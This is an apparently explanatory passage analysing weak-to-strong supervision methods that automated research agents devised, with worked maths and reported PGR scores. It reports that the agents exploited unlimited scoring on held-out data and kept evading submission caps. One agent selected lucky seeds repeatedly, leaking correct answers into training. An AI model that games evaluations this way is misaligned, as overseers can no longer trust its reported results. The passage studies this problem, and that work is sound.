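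The increase from 0.23 to 0.97 therefore doesn't show how the agents' methods compare with the original loss. The confidence term might have added little with a student only eight times the size of its supervisor, but a single training run in this set-up takes less than two hours, so testing this would have been quick.

### Weights from agreement with a probe

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, weights each weak label by whether a probe of the strong model agrees with it. The probe uses a direction in the model's activations, found without labels, that gives consistent answers when the two responses swap places. The weak labels only determine which end of this direction means that the first response is better.

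If c_probe and c_weak are the confidence of the probe and of the weak label in their own answers, the weight is

w = max(c_probe, c_weak) if they agree

w = ε · min(c_probe, c_weak) if they disagree

where ε is a small number. The method then draws training examples with a frequency that depends on w. Suppose the probe gives A a probability of 0.9. A weak label of 0.7 for A agrees with it, so the weight is 0.9. A weak label of 0.3 for A amounts to 0.7 for B, and with ε = 0.1 the weight is 0.07. If the method draws examples in proportion to w, the first is 13 times as likely to appear.

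The agents' method is a reliability weight that comes close to filtering. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust functions also judge labels from internal activations, but they use the supervisor's activations and need correct labels to learn from. The agents' method instead checks labels using the strong model's own representation, as the original confidence loss does. When the strong model disagrees with a label, the original loss shifts the target towards the strong model's answer, while the agents' method mostly leaves the example out.

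EleutherAI's probes had failed at a similar task. They were trained on the weak labels, so they could learn the supervisor's systematic errors and then accept the labels that contained them. A probe trained without those labels is a more independent check, but the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

The weights also account for part of the 0.93, but how much is unknown. After a first pass of training on the resampled data, the method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in the directions that raise a score computed on 200 unlabelled training examples. The score is higher when the student's predictions are confident and when it gives a response the same probability of being better in either position.

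Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.8 when A comes second. These probabilities differ by 0.1, so the consistency is 0.9. The confidence is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8, and the score is the product, 0.72. A student that gives 0.55 in both orders is perfectly consistent but scores only 0.10. This stage therefore rewards confident predictions, much as an entropy term does, but reduces the reward when the prediction changes with the order of the responses. The final predictions also combine 16 separately trained students. Wen and colleagues report only one PGR for the whole package, so the effect of the weights alone can't be determined from it.

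### Posterior labels from a model of the supervisor's errors

A second method, with a PGR of 0.78, replaces each weak label with an estimate of the probability that each answer is correct. It first asks the untrained strong model the same question with several prompts and with the answers in both orders, then averages the responses to get a prior probability π that answer A is better.

Next, the method learns how the supervisor makes mistakes. It estimates TPR, the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is correct, and FPR, the probability that it picks A when B is correct. Both depend on features of the example, such as the supervisor's confidence and how much the strong model's answer varied between prompts. When the supervisor picks B, Bayes' rule gives

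P(A is correct) = π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)]

In the running example, the strong model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor picks B. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on examples like this one, whichever answer is correct, so TPR is 0.7 and FPR is 0.3. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the posterior for A is 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gave the same target. The table shows how the posterior changes with the supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's prior.

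| Supervisor's accuracy on similar examples | Posterior for A, prior 0.9 | Posterior for A, prior 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Of the designs covered so far, this one comes closest to weighting each source by its reliability. A supervisor that only guesses has no effect on the target, while a very reliable one can overturn a firm preference in the strong model. When the supervisor is 70% reliable, its label overturns a faint preference but not a strong one. The original loss with α = 0.5 gives a target of 0.65 in both cases.

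The method has no correct labels with which to measure the supervisor's accuracy, so it chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable, using the strong model's prior as a guide to the truth. Suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 similar examples, and the supervisor picks A on 66 of them. If the prior is calibrated and the supervisor is equally accurate on both classes, its accuracy must be 70%, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

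But if A is correct on only 70 of the 100 examples, the same 66 picks imply a supervisor accuracy of 90%. The correct posterior for A when the supervisor picks B is then 0.21 instead of 0.79. An overconfident strong model can therefore cause the method to underestimate a good supervisor's accuracy and reverse the label. The method repeats the procedure twice using the trained student's predictions, which helps if the student is better than the untrained model and reinforces the error if it isn't.

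The other published examples also change the influence or target of individual labels. One keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representation, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. Another moves the labels of the least learnable 40% of training examples towards 0.5, and it reached 0.62. The simplest, which reached 0.68, trains for two epochs on the half of the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate.

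That last method is close to the hand-tuned baseline that trains only on confident labels, yet no hand-tuned baseline exceeded 0.23. Either returning to the remaining labels makes a very large difference, or much of the gap comes from how intensively the agents tuned and selected their runs. Running both methods with the same number of attempts would show which explanation is right.

### How much of the gain survives outside the search

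The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so the held-out data worked as a validation set with correct labels. Wen and colleagues considered capping submissions, but found that a cap suppressed the resulting tricks only when it was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

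Choosing a lucky seed would not by itself explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If PGR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 seeds would score about 0.13 above the average. That is much smaller than the rise, but enough to make the ranking of two methods at 0.75 and 0.78 meaningless.

Repeated selection is more serious. In an extreme case, an agent trained many seeds, kept the one with the best score and used that model to train the next generation. Each choice passed some information about the correct answers into training. The later students could be truly better than the first ones, but this way of improving them would not work without correct labels to score against.

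The researchers also tested two of the agents' methods, developed on chat preferences, on judging mathematics and code. They retuned the settings but left the components unchanged. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much weaker for code.

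These results make it unlikely that the best method merely fitted the chat test set. They don't show that either weighting design helps, because none of the published examples has the winning PGR of 0.97, and the accounts don't identify the transferred methods. Retuning on the new tasks may also have used correct labels.

The posterior-label method did get a test of its own. Wen and colleagues tried it on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as the posterior-label method with a PGR of 0.78.)

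The researchers found that Sonnet 4's untrained preferences were too weak to correct many labels. For example, if the prior for A is 0.52 and the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the formula gives A a posterior of 0.32 when the supervisor picks B. The supervisor's label alone would give 0.30, so the method is almost the same as plain training. The researchers asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two responses, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a more useful prior.

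No later rerun appears to have compared either weighting design with the original confidence loss. The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), instead used agents to reduce ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. Other agents cannot yet be relied on to check such results for hacks, since *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) reported that current research agents could not adequately locate them.
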